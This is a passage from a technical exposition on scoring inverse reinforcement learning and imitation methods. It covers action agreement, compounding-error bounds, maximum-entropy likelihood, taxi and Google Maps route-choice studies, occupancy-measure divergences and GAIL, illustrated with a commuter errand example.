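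In the second test, a boat had to cross a small lake as quickly as possible in changing wind. The score was the share of states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's. The natural gradient again did clearly better than max margin. Like the loss that the method minimises, this share measures agreement in actions, but it gives every state the same weight. Neither test's results include how much value the learned policies lost.

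### One wrong action in the wrong place

Ratia and colleagues repeated the sailing test with 5,120 demonstrated trips and recorded the true return as well as the agreement. They compared Neu and Szepesvári's method with one that matches features and one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, running each with three ways of computing the derivative. The demonstrator's return was −11.76.

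Two of the nine combinations agreed with the demonstrator in exactly 93.91% of states. One of them, a likelihood method, had a return of −11.76, while the other, a version of Neu and Szepesvári's method, had a return of −416.44. Higher agreement sometimes came with a lower return. A feature-matching method with 85.43% agreement had a return of −395.45, while another version of Neu and Szepesvári's method, with 91.05% agreement, had a return of −2,035.15. Most of the lost reward came from a few wrong actions that sailed the boat into the wind, which the true reward penalises with a weight of −100,000.

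Ratia and colleagues also designed a gridworld in which a single mistake can have serious consequences. One corner is slightly better than everywhere else, but the way there leads along a narrow passage beside a pit. Suppose such a grid has 100 cells, and a learner chooses the demonstrator's action in all of them except one cell in the passage, where it steps into the pit. Agreement is 99%, even though every trip through the passage fails.

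Weighting by visits doesn't solve the problem. If a demonstrated run has 100 steps and passes through that cell once, the cell's weight is 0.01 and the mistake adds only 0.02 to the squared loss. This is close to the natural gradient's loss of 0.0163 with noisy features, so a reader can't tell from a loss of that size whether the learner's mistake was harmless or fatal.

In the actual experiment, all three methods achieved returns above 0.95 when they used the full derivative, compared with the demonstrator's 0.9964. The shortfall came mainly from runs that got stuck on poor solutions, in which the learner fell into the pit or was slow to get out. Arora and Doshi consider action agreement inadequate because a single mistake can be crucial.

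Agreement can also be too strict a measure. The likelihood method that matched the demonstrator's return in the sailing test still chose different actions in about 6% of states, presumably because some headings were equally good or because the boat rarely reached those states. Arora and colleagues likewise warn that a small loss of value does not guarantee high accuracy when a problem has several optimal policies.

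Sometimes researchers can remove the ties. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) inferred rewards from parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammar. They treated each tree as the work of an expert who applies one grammar rule at a time. The expert could expand the branches in any order and end up with the same tree, so many actions were equally good. They therefore let the expert expand only the leftmost open branch, which left the value of the best tree unchanged. They could do this because they knew in advance which actions were equivalent. Someone watching the commuter doesn't know whether the two shops are equally attractive or whether the choice depends on something the observer can't see.

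### Small errors in long tasks

A learner who makes a mistake may end up in a state that the demonstrator never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard form of the bound:

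$$C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Here $C$ is the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, each of which has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that *the demonstrator* visits.

*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the proof step by step. The chance that the learner makes any mistake during the task is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the learner might incur the full cost of 1 in every remaining step, so a mistake adds at most $T$ to the total cost. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\epsilon$.

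Suppose the narrow passage is long and any wrong step leads into a pit with no way out. The demonstrator incurs no penalty, and a learner in the pit incurs a penalty of 1 per step. A learner who agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time spends on average about 37 of 100 steps in the pit. In a task of 1,000 steps, the same learner spends about 901 steps there, although its agreement score is still 99%.

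The worst case is better if mistakes are easy to correct. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only linearly in $T$ when $u$ is constant. But in this bound $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that *the learner* visits. Measuring it requires running the learner and asking the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches. Their training method, DAgger, collects these answers, adds them to the data and retrains the learner.

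Discounted problems have a similar bound. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that

$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's states. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Two policies can't differ in value by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in any case, so the bound guarantees nothing once the average difference reaches 1%. A sharper analysis wouldn't help much, because *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the loss really is this large, up to a constant factor.

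These results describe the worst case for a given level of agreement. Whether a good learning method can avoid it depends on what else is assumed. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no method avoids quadratic growth, even if it can question a deterministic demonstrator during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes that the demonstrator follows one deterministic policy throughout the task, that the learner chooses from a limited set of policies that includes it, and that the total reward has a fixed upper limit. Under these assumptions, a learner who copies actions by maximising their likelihood needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. In the paper's experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the learner's loss did not grow with the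 length of the task.

Foster and colleagues agree that the quadratic bound is tight for the share of wrong actions. Some learners who copy actions can therefore still do well in a long task, but a high agreement score alone can't show that a particular learner will. Foster and colleagues also find that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general if the demonstrator randomises, as the commuter appears to.

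### What a reward adds to copied actions

Neu and Szepesvári infer a reward so that the learner can plan in states where it has no demonstration to copy, as the robot driver must at an unfamiliar junction. The quality of the plan depends on how accurate the reward is in the states that the demonstrator avoided.

Their loss can't show this advantage because it gives no weight to states the demonstrator never visited, and learned behaviour accuracy ignores the same states. The share of all states used in the sailing test does include them, but that test compared two methods that both infer a reward. Neither experiment included a learner that only copied actions, so the results don't show how much the reward contributed.

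The parsing study comes closer to such a test, because it scored the parsers on sentences outside the training data. Its reward assigned a number to each of 3,392 grammar rules, so it could rank possible trees for a new sentence. On one set of test sentences, Neu and Szepesvári's method reduced the errors of a standard parser by 26.46%, compared with 20.73% for a maximum entropy method. The difference between the two methods was no longer significant when they repeated the test on different divisions of the data. The improvement over the standard parser suggests that the learned numbers are useful for new sentences. It isn't evidence that the people who drew the original trees were trying to maximize that reward, and Neu and Szepesvári write that in their method "the rewards are used only for parameterizing the class of policies available".

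*DIML* (2026), which infers the payoffs of a game from the moves of players who are still learning it, warns that a method may fit the observed actions well and still recover the wrong incentives. The paper therefore also reports errors in payoff differences and checks predictions of what the players would do if they learned differently.

The swapped reward in the errand example fits the behaviour almost perfectly, even though its incentives are wrong. Under Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 5$, the true and swapped rewards both have a squared loss of about 0.00002, because exchanging the values of "no stop" and "both" only exchanges the tiny probabilities of two options that the commuter never takes. But if the commuter had to choose between these two options, the true reward would predict a walk straight home, and the swapped reward would predict a visit to both shops.

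## Scoring a reward by the likelihood of the demonstrations

An observer can score an inferred reward by calculating how probable the recorded behaviour would be if that reward were right. This probability is the likelihood of the reward, and calculating it requires a behaviour model, such as Boltzmann choice. Unlike comparing action probabilities, this method doesn't require the demonstrator's own probabilities, which an observer can only estimate by counting.

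The probability of a long record is tiny, so researchers usually take its natural logarithm and average it over days, trips or actions, which gives a score in nats. A score of 0 means that the model predicted everything with certainty, and all other scores are negative. If one model scores 1 nat per day higher than another, a recorded day is typically $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable under the higher-scoring model.

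In the errand example, the commuter makes exactly one stop every day, and all four rewards treat the two shops alike. The score is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the commuter stops at one given shop and not the other.

| Reward | Nats per day, $\beta = 1$ | Nats per day, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| True | −0.862 | −0.697 |
| Swapped | −0.862 | −0.697 |
| Zero | −1.386 | −1.386 |
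| Additive | −1.627 | −5.013 |

The additive reward comes last because it makes two stops the most probable choice. The learner who alternates between no stops and two stops scores even lower. That learner never makes exactly one stop, so the recorded days have zero probability and the score is minus infinity.

### From matched features to maximum likelihood

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived a likelihood from feature matching. Some behaviours that match the demonstrator's features favour particular routes for reasons unrelated to those features, so the researchers used the maximum entropy principle to pick the most random of the matching behaviours.

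Suppose first that every action has a certain result, as a turn on a road network does. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, without discounting, and let $\mu_E$ be their average over the demonstrations. The task is to find probabilities $P(\tau)$ that maximise the entropy

$$-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\ln P(\tau)$$

under two conditions: the probabilities add up to 1, and the features match, so that $\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E$. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, a number $\lambda$ for the sum and a vector $w$, with one entry per feature, for the match. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

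$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + \lambda + w\cdot f(\tau) = 0,$$

and solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau')\big).$$

The multipliers are the reward weights, and $w\cdot f(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The resulting model is Boltzmann choice among whole trajectories with $\beta = 1$.

The remaining step is to find the weights. Under this formula, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

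$$L(w) = w\cdot\mu_E - \ln Z(w),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau) f(\tau).$$

The sum on the right is the feature totals that the model predicts, so the gradient is the demonstrated totals minus the predicted ones. A weight should rise if the demonstrator collects more of its feature than the model predicts, and fall if the demonstrator collects less. The gradient is zero exactly when the totals match. Because $\ln Z$ is convex, every local maximum is global, so any weights that make the totals match maximise the likelihood.

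Abbeel and Ng's projection version set the weights equal to this gap, so they became zero at a perfect match. Here the gap only determines how the weights change, so a perfect match leaves them as they are.

Under maximum entropy, matching the demonstrated features guarantees the best likelihood that the features allow, but that likelihood may be poor. In the errand example with two features, weights of (0, 0) give each of the four options a probability of ¼. The predicted features are then (½, ½), which already match the demonstrated ones, so maximum entropy fits the zero reward. This reward scores −1.386 nats per day, and no reward that adds up values for the two visits can do better. A model that gave each single stop a probability of ½ would score −0.693.

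A real road network has too many trajectories in $Z$ to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination. For each state, they sum the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. An action's probability is its share of this sum. They then work forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each state under the model, and multiply these visits by the state's features to get the predicted feature totals.

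The likelihood also makes sense for rewards that are not weighted sums of features. Gleave and Toyer show that the same procedure works for other rewards, such as a neural network, if the derivatives of the reward replace the features. The derivation from entropy and matched features then no longer applies, but they note that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Whole paths and single actions

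Neu and Szepesvári also use Boltzmann choice, but they apply it to one action at a time and value each action by its best continuation. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes from A to B that have equal reward. At A the driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2.

In the path model, each route has a probability of one third. In the action model, the two roads at A lead to equally good best routes, so each road gets one half. The fork then splits its half between routes 1 and 2, which get a quarter each. On the way back from B to A, the same routes branch differently, so these probabilities change.

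This effect, known as label bias, favours routes with few branches and can make the best route less probable than a worse one. It also distorts the inferred reward. If drivers took all three routes equally often, an observer using the action model would infer that route 3 was worse than the others by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Label bias doesn't arise merely because the model chooses step by step. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, show how step-by-step choices can produce the path model exactly. The best continuation has to give way to a "soft" value that counts all continuations:

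$$V(s) = \ln\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. Each action has the probability $\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$. Multiplying these along a route cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the exponential of the route's total reward, divided by a constant. In the example, the road to the fork is worth $\ln 2$ more than route 3, because it leads to two good routes instead of one. It therefore gets a probability of two thirds, which the fork divides equally. Economists use the same calculation under the name recursive logit.

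Whether the path model is right to give each route one third depends on the roads. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in the side on which they pass a small square, a driver may see them as a single route. The action model's probabilities, a quarter each for routes 1 and 2 and a half for the other route, are then more realistic. Transport researchers have long struggled with overlapping routes, and Tran and colleagues list several corrections for them, so the path model's answer is not automatically the unbiased one.

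### When actions have random results

The path formula holds only if each action has a single, certain result. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls this restriction one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions. For a given set of actions, this makes high-reward outcomes more likely than they really are, as if the demonstrator could choose the outcomes of chance.

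Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an agent that can take a safe path to a goal with a reward of 1 or try a shortcut. The shortcut leads to the goal half of the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of $e$, the successful shortcut ½$e$, and the failed shortcut practically nothing. The path formula therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost always reaches the goal when it does. No agent can behave like this, because the shortcut fails half of the time whatever the agent wants.

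The causal version of maximum entropy corrects the error. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that this version measures only the randomness of the actions, each of which may depend on past states but not on future ones. The shortcut's value is then its average, −49.5, and the agent almost never takes it. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal and path versions are identical when each action has only one possible result, so the distinction doesn't matter for route choice on a fixed road network.

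A low likelihood can also come from the calculation instead of the reward model. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proves that the original 2008 algorithm computes the gradient only approximately in some random environments, and derives an exact algorithm for the same path model. On a simulated frozen lake, a 4 by 4 grid where moves can slip, the exact algorithm reached a log-likelihood of −133 with 50 demonstrations, compared with −336 for the original. Its reward also led to much better policies, with a total loss of value across states of 55 instead of 634.

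Even the exact algorithm didn't bring the loss to zero on the lake, where an optimal demonstrator reaches the goal in only about 82% of runs. The loss fell to zero when Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed runs from the demonstrations. This fits the weakness of the path model, under which an unlucky slip can be interpreted as something the demonstrator wanted.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars recorded their positions for 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the positions to a road network with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, then split the record wherever a driver stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth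 of the rest, about 1,850 trips, for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

The reward's 22 features measured the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. All drivers shared one set of weights. Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log probability |
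|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path model (maximum entropy) | **78.79%** | **52.98%** | **−6.85** |

The first two scores compare a single predicted route with the actual one. The log probability also depends on how much probability the model assigns to the routes it ranks lower. Models that output only a best route, such as the maximum margin model, have no log probability.

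The path model did best on all three scores, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. On shared distance, its most probable route beat the action model's by only 1.5 percentage points. The difference of 1.06 nats in log probability looks larger, because it makes a typical recorded route almost three times as probable under the path model as under the action model, although the probability under the path model was still only about 1 in 940.

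The text describes the log probabilities as an average over the training set, but the table's caption describes them as the probability of withheld paths. Which one is right probably makes little difference, since 22 weights can't memorise 1,850 trips. A greater concern is that the researchers fitted the path model to a limited set of reasonably good routes, which made training faster. A model that divides its probability among fewer routes can give more to each, so the comparison is fair only if the action model had the same restriction.

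A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the same drivers but trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20%. It also added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate feature for every road segment. The predicted routes now shared 82.6% of their distance with the actual ones, and 61.0% of trips had at least 90% of their distance in common. The fastest-route model scored about the same as before, 72.5% and 44.0%, so the new test trips were probably not much easier. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the additional features and how much from the additional training trips.

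### Larger studies of route choice

The team that used Google Maps data repeated the comparison between path and action models on a much larger scale. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, first tested many combinations in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse. They counted a route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route perfectly. The results for car trips were:

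| Form of the reward | Path model: log-likelihood / exact matches | Action model: log-likelihood / exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | −4.441 / 45.2% | −3.933 / 45.2% |
| Separate weight for every road segment | **−26.749** / 49.2% | **−26.840** / 49.0% |
| Neural network | −3.729 / 45.4% | −3.621 / 46.2% |
| Network plus separate weights | −2.889 / 50.1% | −2.970 / 49.9% |

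The path model's advantage from the taxi study has almost disappeared. The action model does slightly better with two of the simpler rewards and slightly worse with the best one. On trips by moped and scooter, the action model does better even with the best reward. Label bias occurs in the three-route example, but it seems to have had little effect on the quality of these predictions.

Barnes and colleagues got their best results from a mixed model that considers all continuations for the next ten steps, like the path model, and only the best one after that. It scored −2.881, matched 50.3% of car routes exactly, and trained 70% faster than the path model. They suggest that travellers may plan in a similar way, though such a small improvement is weak evidence for how people think.

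In the second row of the table, giving every road segment its own weight increased the exact matches by about four percentage points but made the likelihood far worse. Exact matching depends only on which route is ranked first, while likelihood depends on how much probability each chosen route receives. The separate weights probably ranked good routes first but gave much too little probability to the alternatives that some travellers chose. This might not matter for recommending a route, but it would matter to a traffic planner who needs to know how many people will choose each road.

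Some newer work doesn't use likelihood. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, used 131,792 car trips in three districts of Seoul. A neural network estimates how undesirable each road seems to a particular driver on a particular trip, and a shortest-path search finds the route with the lowest total. Training adjusts the network to make that route match the one the driver took. The method reproduced routes better than five other models, including recursive logit and a modern form of inverse reinforcement learning.

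### Reward scale and noise

In the Seoul method, doubling the cost of every road leaves the lowest-cost route unchanged, so route matching can't determine the scale of the costs. Kim, Kang and Sohn therefore add a penalty that keeps the estimated costs close to observed travel times. An estimate that a driver treats the bridge as a ten-minute delay then depends on both the driver's choices and the penalty.

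The likelihood changes with the scale of the reward. Tran and colleagues point out, however, that it can't separate this scale from the noise in the demonstrator's choices, because Boltzmann choice depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Most methods set $\beta$ to 1, so the size of the inferred reward also depends on how reliably the demonstrator chooses.

This matters when an observer compares candidate rewards. At $\beta = 1$, the true reward scores −0.862 in the errand example, while five times the *swapped* reward scores −0.697. The wrong reward scores higher only because its scale suits a commuter who never makes mistakes. To compare the candidates fairly, the observer must first find the best $\beta$ for each one. The true and swapped rewards then tie again, and the additive reward does best at $\beta = 0$, where it has no effect on the predicted choices and scores the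 same as the zero reward.

For the true reward, no finite $\beta$ is best. Since the commuter never goes straight home or makes two stops, every increase in $\beta$ improves the score, which approaches −0.693 but never reaches it. A method that fits the weights freely would keep increasing them for the same reason. In the companion paper on taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for large weights, which also prevents rare features from explaining individual trips too perfectly.

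### A baseline and a ceiling

A log-likelihood alone doesn't show whether a model is good. The mixture model of Barnes and colleagues scored −2.881 in the nine test areas, and the version they trained for the whole world scored −8.194, but they matched 50.3% and 49.6% of routes exactly. Longer trips and denser road networks offer more alternatives, and each alternative takes some probability away from the demonstrated route, so scores from different sets of trips are not comparable.

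One useful reference point is the score of a model that knows nothing about the demonstrator. The companion taxi paper includes one for 55,725 decisions at intersections:

| Model | Correct turns | Log-likelihood per decision | Typical probability of the actual turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 | 46% |
| Best model based on previous roads | 86.2% | −0.319 | 73% |
| Path model, no context | 91.0% | −0.240 | 79% |
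| Path model, with time and traffic | 93.2% | −0.201 | 82% |

Without the first row, a reader might mistake −0.319 for a poor result or −0.781 for a decent one. The last column is the exponential of the score, which is easier to interpret.

The other reference point is the best score any model could reach. In the errand example it is −0.693, because nothing in the record predicts which shop the commuter will choose. The zero reward, which amounts to random guessing, scores −1.386. With $\beta = 1$, the true reward scores about 76% of the way from random guessing to the best possible score, and with $\beta = 5$, more than 99%.

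For taxi drivers, the highest achievable log-likelihood is unknown. It is below zero because two drivers may take different turns in the same situation, so the recorded information doesn't fully predict their choices. A flexible model that predicts turns directly, without any reward, can help to estimate this ceiling. If that model scores much higher than the inferred reward, the reward or the behaviour model is missing something that helps predict the turns. Otherwise, the remaining error may be randomness that can't be predicted from these data.

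Reaching the ceiling doesn't settle which reward is right either, since a reward built with Rawat and Rust's logarithm recipe can reach it too.

### Withheld data

A model with enough adjustable parts can memorise the trips it learned from and so assign them a high probability. Researchers therefore set aside some demonstrations and calculate the likelihood on those. The companion taxi paper shows what can go wrong with one of its simpler models, which predicts each turn from earlier decisions at the same intersection by drivers whose destinations lie in the same grid cell.

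A finer grid uses more precise information, but it leaves fewer past trips in each cell. The model predicted 85.8% of the withheld turns correctly and scored −0.322 with a single cell for the whole map, but predicted only 59.3% and scored −0.551 with four million cells. The finer grid would have looked like an improvement if the model had been scored on its training trips.

The choice of withheld trips also matters. Barnes and colleagues separated training and test trips by date. Kim, Kang and Sohn divided theirs at random but also built a harder test from 3,668 trips between 546 pairs of places where drivers had taken many different routes, so a model that always predicts the most popular route would do badly on it. Snoswell and colleagues withheld 30% of 19,359 taxi trips in Porto and, as a check, also tested a model with random reward weights. Both that model and the 2008 algorithm did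 much worse than predicting the shortest route.

According to Tran and colleagues, withheld trajectories estimate how well a model predicts the same population, on the same network, with the actions that appear in the data. They recommend interventions or constructed data with known parameters to test whether the model has recovered the right reward. In the errand example, withholding half of the days doesn't help, because the commuter still makes exactly one stop on each of them. The true and swapped rewards therefore have the same likelihood as each other on the withheld days, just as they do on the rest, however many days there are.

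### What a mistake reveals

A single mistake can distinguish the two rewards, even though a thousand days with one stop each would favour neither. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the commuter walks straight home one day. The probability of this is about 0.155 under the true reward and about 0.00005 under the swapped reward. The ratio is $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, so this one day favours the true reward by 8 nats.

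A more reliable commuter provides stronger evidence but less often. With $\beta = 5$, a day without stops provides 40 nats of evidence but happens only about once in 300 days. On average, the observer gains about 1.2 nats per day at $\beta = 1$, 0.13 at $\beta = 5$, and nothing from a perfect commuter. Mistakes are informative because they show how the commuter ranks options that a perfect optimiser would never choose.

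The 8 nats depend on mistakes following Boltzmann choice. If the commuter went straight home because both shops were closed, that day is no evidence of how much worse two stops would have been, and the observer who counts it as a mistake will be far too confident.

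## Matching the distribution of states and actions

A likelihood is averaged over the demonstrations, so it depends only on the model's predictions along the paths the demonstrator took. A learner acting on the inferred reward may reach states the demonstrator never visited. Another test is therefore to run the policy induced by that reward and compare how often it and the demonstrator reach each state and take each action there.

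### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The errand example has one decision per day, so the occupancy measure is the share of days on which the commuter takes each option, which is (0, ½, ½, 0) for no stop, bakery, newsagent and both.

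Feature expectations are weighted sums of these shares:

$$\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore agree on every feature anyone could define, including "both visited", which the observer forgot to record. Policies that agree only on the recorded features can have different occupancy measures. For example, the learner who alternates between no stops and two stops matches the demonstrator on both recorded features, but its occupancy measure is (½, 0, 0, ½), which differs from the demonstrator's.

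Replacing $\phi$ with a reward $r$ gives the value of the policy, so policies with equal occupancy also have equal value under every reward on states and actions, whether or not it is linear in the features. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) also uses the fact that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. If two policies' occupancies match exactly, the policies therefore behave identically, at least in the states the demonstrator visits.

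### Four ways to measure the gap

Real learners don't match perfectly, and researchers measure the remaining gap in several ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. It isn't symmetric, so it comes in two versions. The forward version averages over the demonstrator's behaviour and the reverse version over the learner's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\ln\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\ln\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_E}.$$

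The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average $m=\tfrac12(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m).$$

A different approach is to choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions and look for the one on which the two policies differ most:

$$d_{\mathcal F}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)f(s,a).$$

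If $\mathcal F$ contains only weighted sums of the features, with weights of length at most 1, this is the distance between feature expectations, as *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* points out. If it contains every function with values between −1 and 1, it is the sum of the absolute differences in occupancy. For four learners in the errand example, the measures are:

| Learner's policy | Feature distance | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | Largest gap, all tests from −1 to 1 | True value per day |
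|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the commuter's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bakery every day | 0.707 | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.216 | 1 | 1 |
| All four options equally often | 0 | 0.693 | ∞ | 0.216 | 1 | −1.5 |
| No stop or both, half each | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.693 | 2 | −4 |

The forward KL divergence is infinite if the learner never does something that the demonstrator does, but it penalises additional behaviour only lightly. It equals the amount by which the learner's average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible. For the uniform learner, this is 0.693, the difference between its −1.386 nats per day and the best possible −0.693. The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the learner does something the demonstrator never does, but it penalises omissions only lightly, such as never visiting the newsagent.

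The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts both kinds of error and never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.693$, its value when the two policies' distributions do not overlap. It detects the alternating learner's error. But it is 0.216 for both the learner who goes to the bakery every day and the uniform learner, although only the uniform learner loses value. None of the divergences depends on the reward, so they don't measure how much a particular difference matters.

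### Generative adversarial imitation learning

A large environment has too many state-action pairs to list the occupancy of each one. Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning and found a way to estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence from samples.

They took the causal version of maximum entropy and allowed every possible cost function $c$, where a cost is a negative reward. To keep such a large class under control they added a regulariser $\psi(c)$, a penalty that makes some cost functions less eligible than others. They then proved that inferring a cost and planning with it produces the same policy as solving

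$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_c\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. The regulariser thus determines how the method measures the gap in occupancy. A constant $\psi$ forces an exact match everywhere. A $\psi$ that is zero for linear costs with weights of length at most 1, and infinite for all others, gives Abbeel and Ng's feature distance.

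Ho and Ermon's own choice allows any negative cost and averages a penalty over the demonstrator's behaviour:

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[-c(s,a)-\ln\!\big(1-e^{c(s,a)}\big)\big].$$

Putting this into the formula for $\psi^*$ cancels the two terms $\rho_E\,c$. Writing $D=e^c$, which lies between 0 and 1, then leaves

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\max_D\ \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\ln D+\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\ln(1-D).$$

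This is the score of a classifier, called the discriminator, that receives a state-action pair and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from the learner and not the demonstrator. The best possible discriminator is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, and its score equals $2\,\mathrm{JS}-2\ln2$. (Ho and Ermon define the divergence without the factors of ½, so their values are twice as large.)

The errand example confirms the formula. Against the uniform learner, the best discriminator gives $D=1$ for "no stop" and "both", which only the learner chooses, and $D=\tfrac14/(\tfrac14+\tfrac12)=\tfrac13$ for each single stop. Its score is ½ ln ⅓ + ln ⅔ ≈ −0.955. Halving this score and then adding 0.693 gives 0.216, as in the table.

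Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these better from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy a little, using $\ln D$ as the cost.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true cost. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. On most of the harder tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. It fully matched the demonstrator on the humanoid task, where behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the method on a simple reaching task. Feature matching did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot, which suggests that its features missed something important.

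*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) still uses a discriminator to provide the reward, and focuses on improving the learner's model of the environment, particularly the parts needed to recover from mistakes.

### Does the choice of divergence matter?

Two studies from 2019 showed that many imitation methods minimise one of these divergences. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, write them all in the form

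$$D_f=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Different choices of $f$ give the two KL divergences, Jensen–Shannon and others.

Ke and colleagues argue for the reverse KL divergence when the demonstrator has several good options. Suppose a driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, and the learner's policy can only produce a single bell-shaped spread of steering angles. Minimising the forward divergence tends to give a spread wide enough to cover both sides, so the car often hits the tree. Minimising the reverse divergence tends to give a policy that picks one side. In a test with three actions, of which the demonstrator used two equally often, minimising the reverse divergence gave a policy that always took one of the two, while minimising the forward or Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a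 policy that sometimes took the third.

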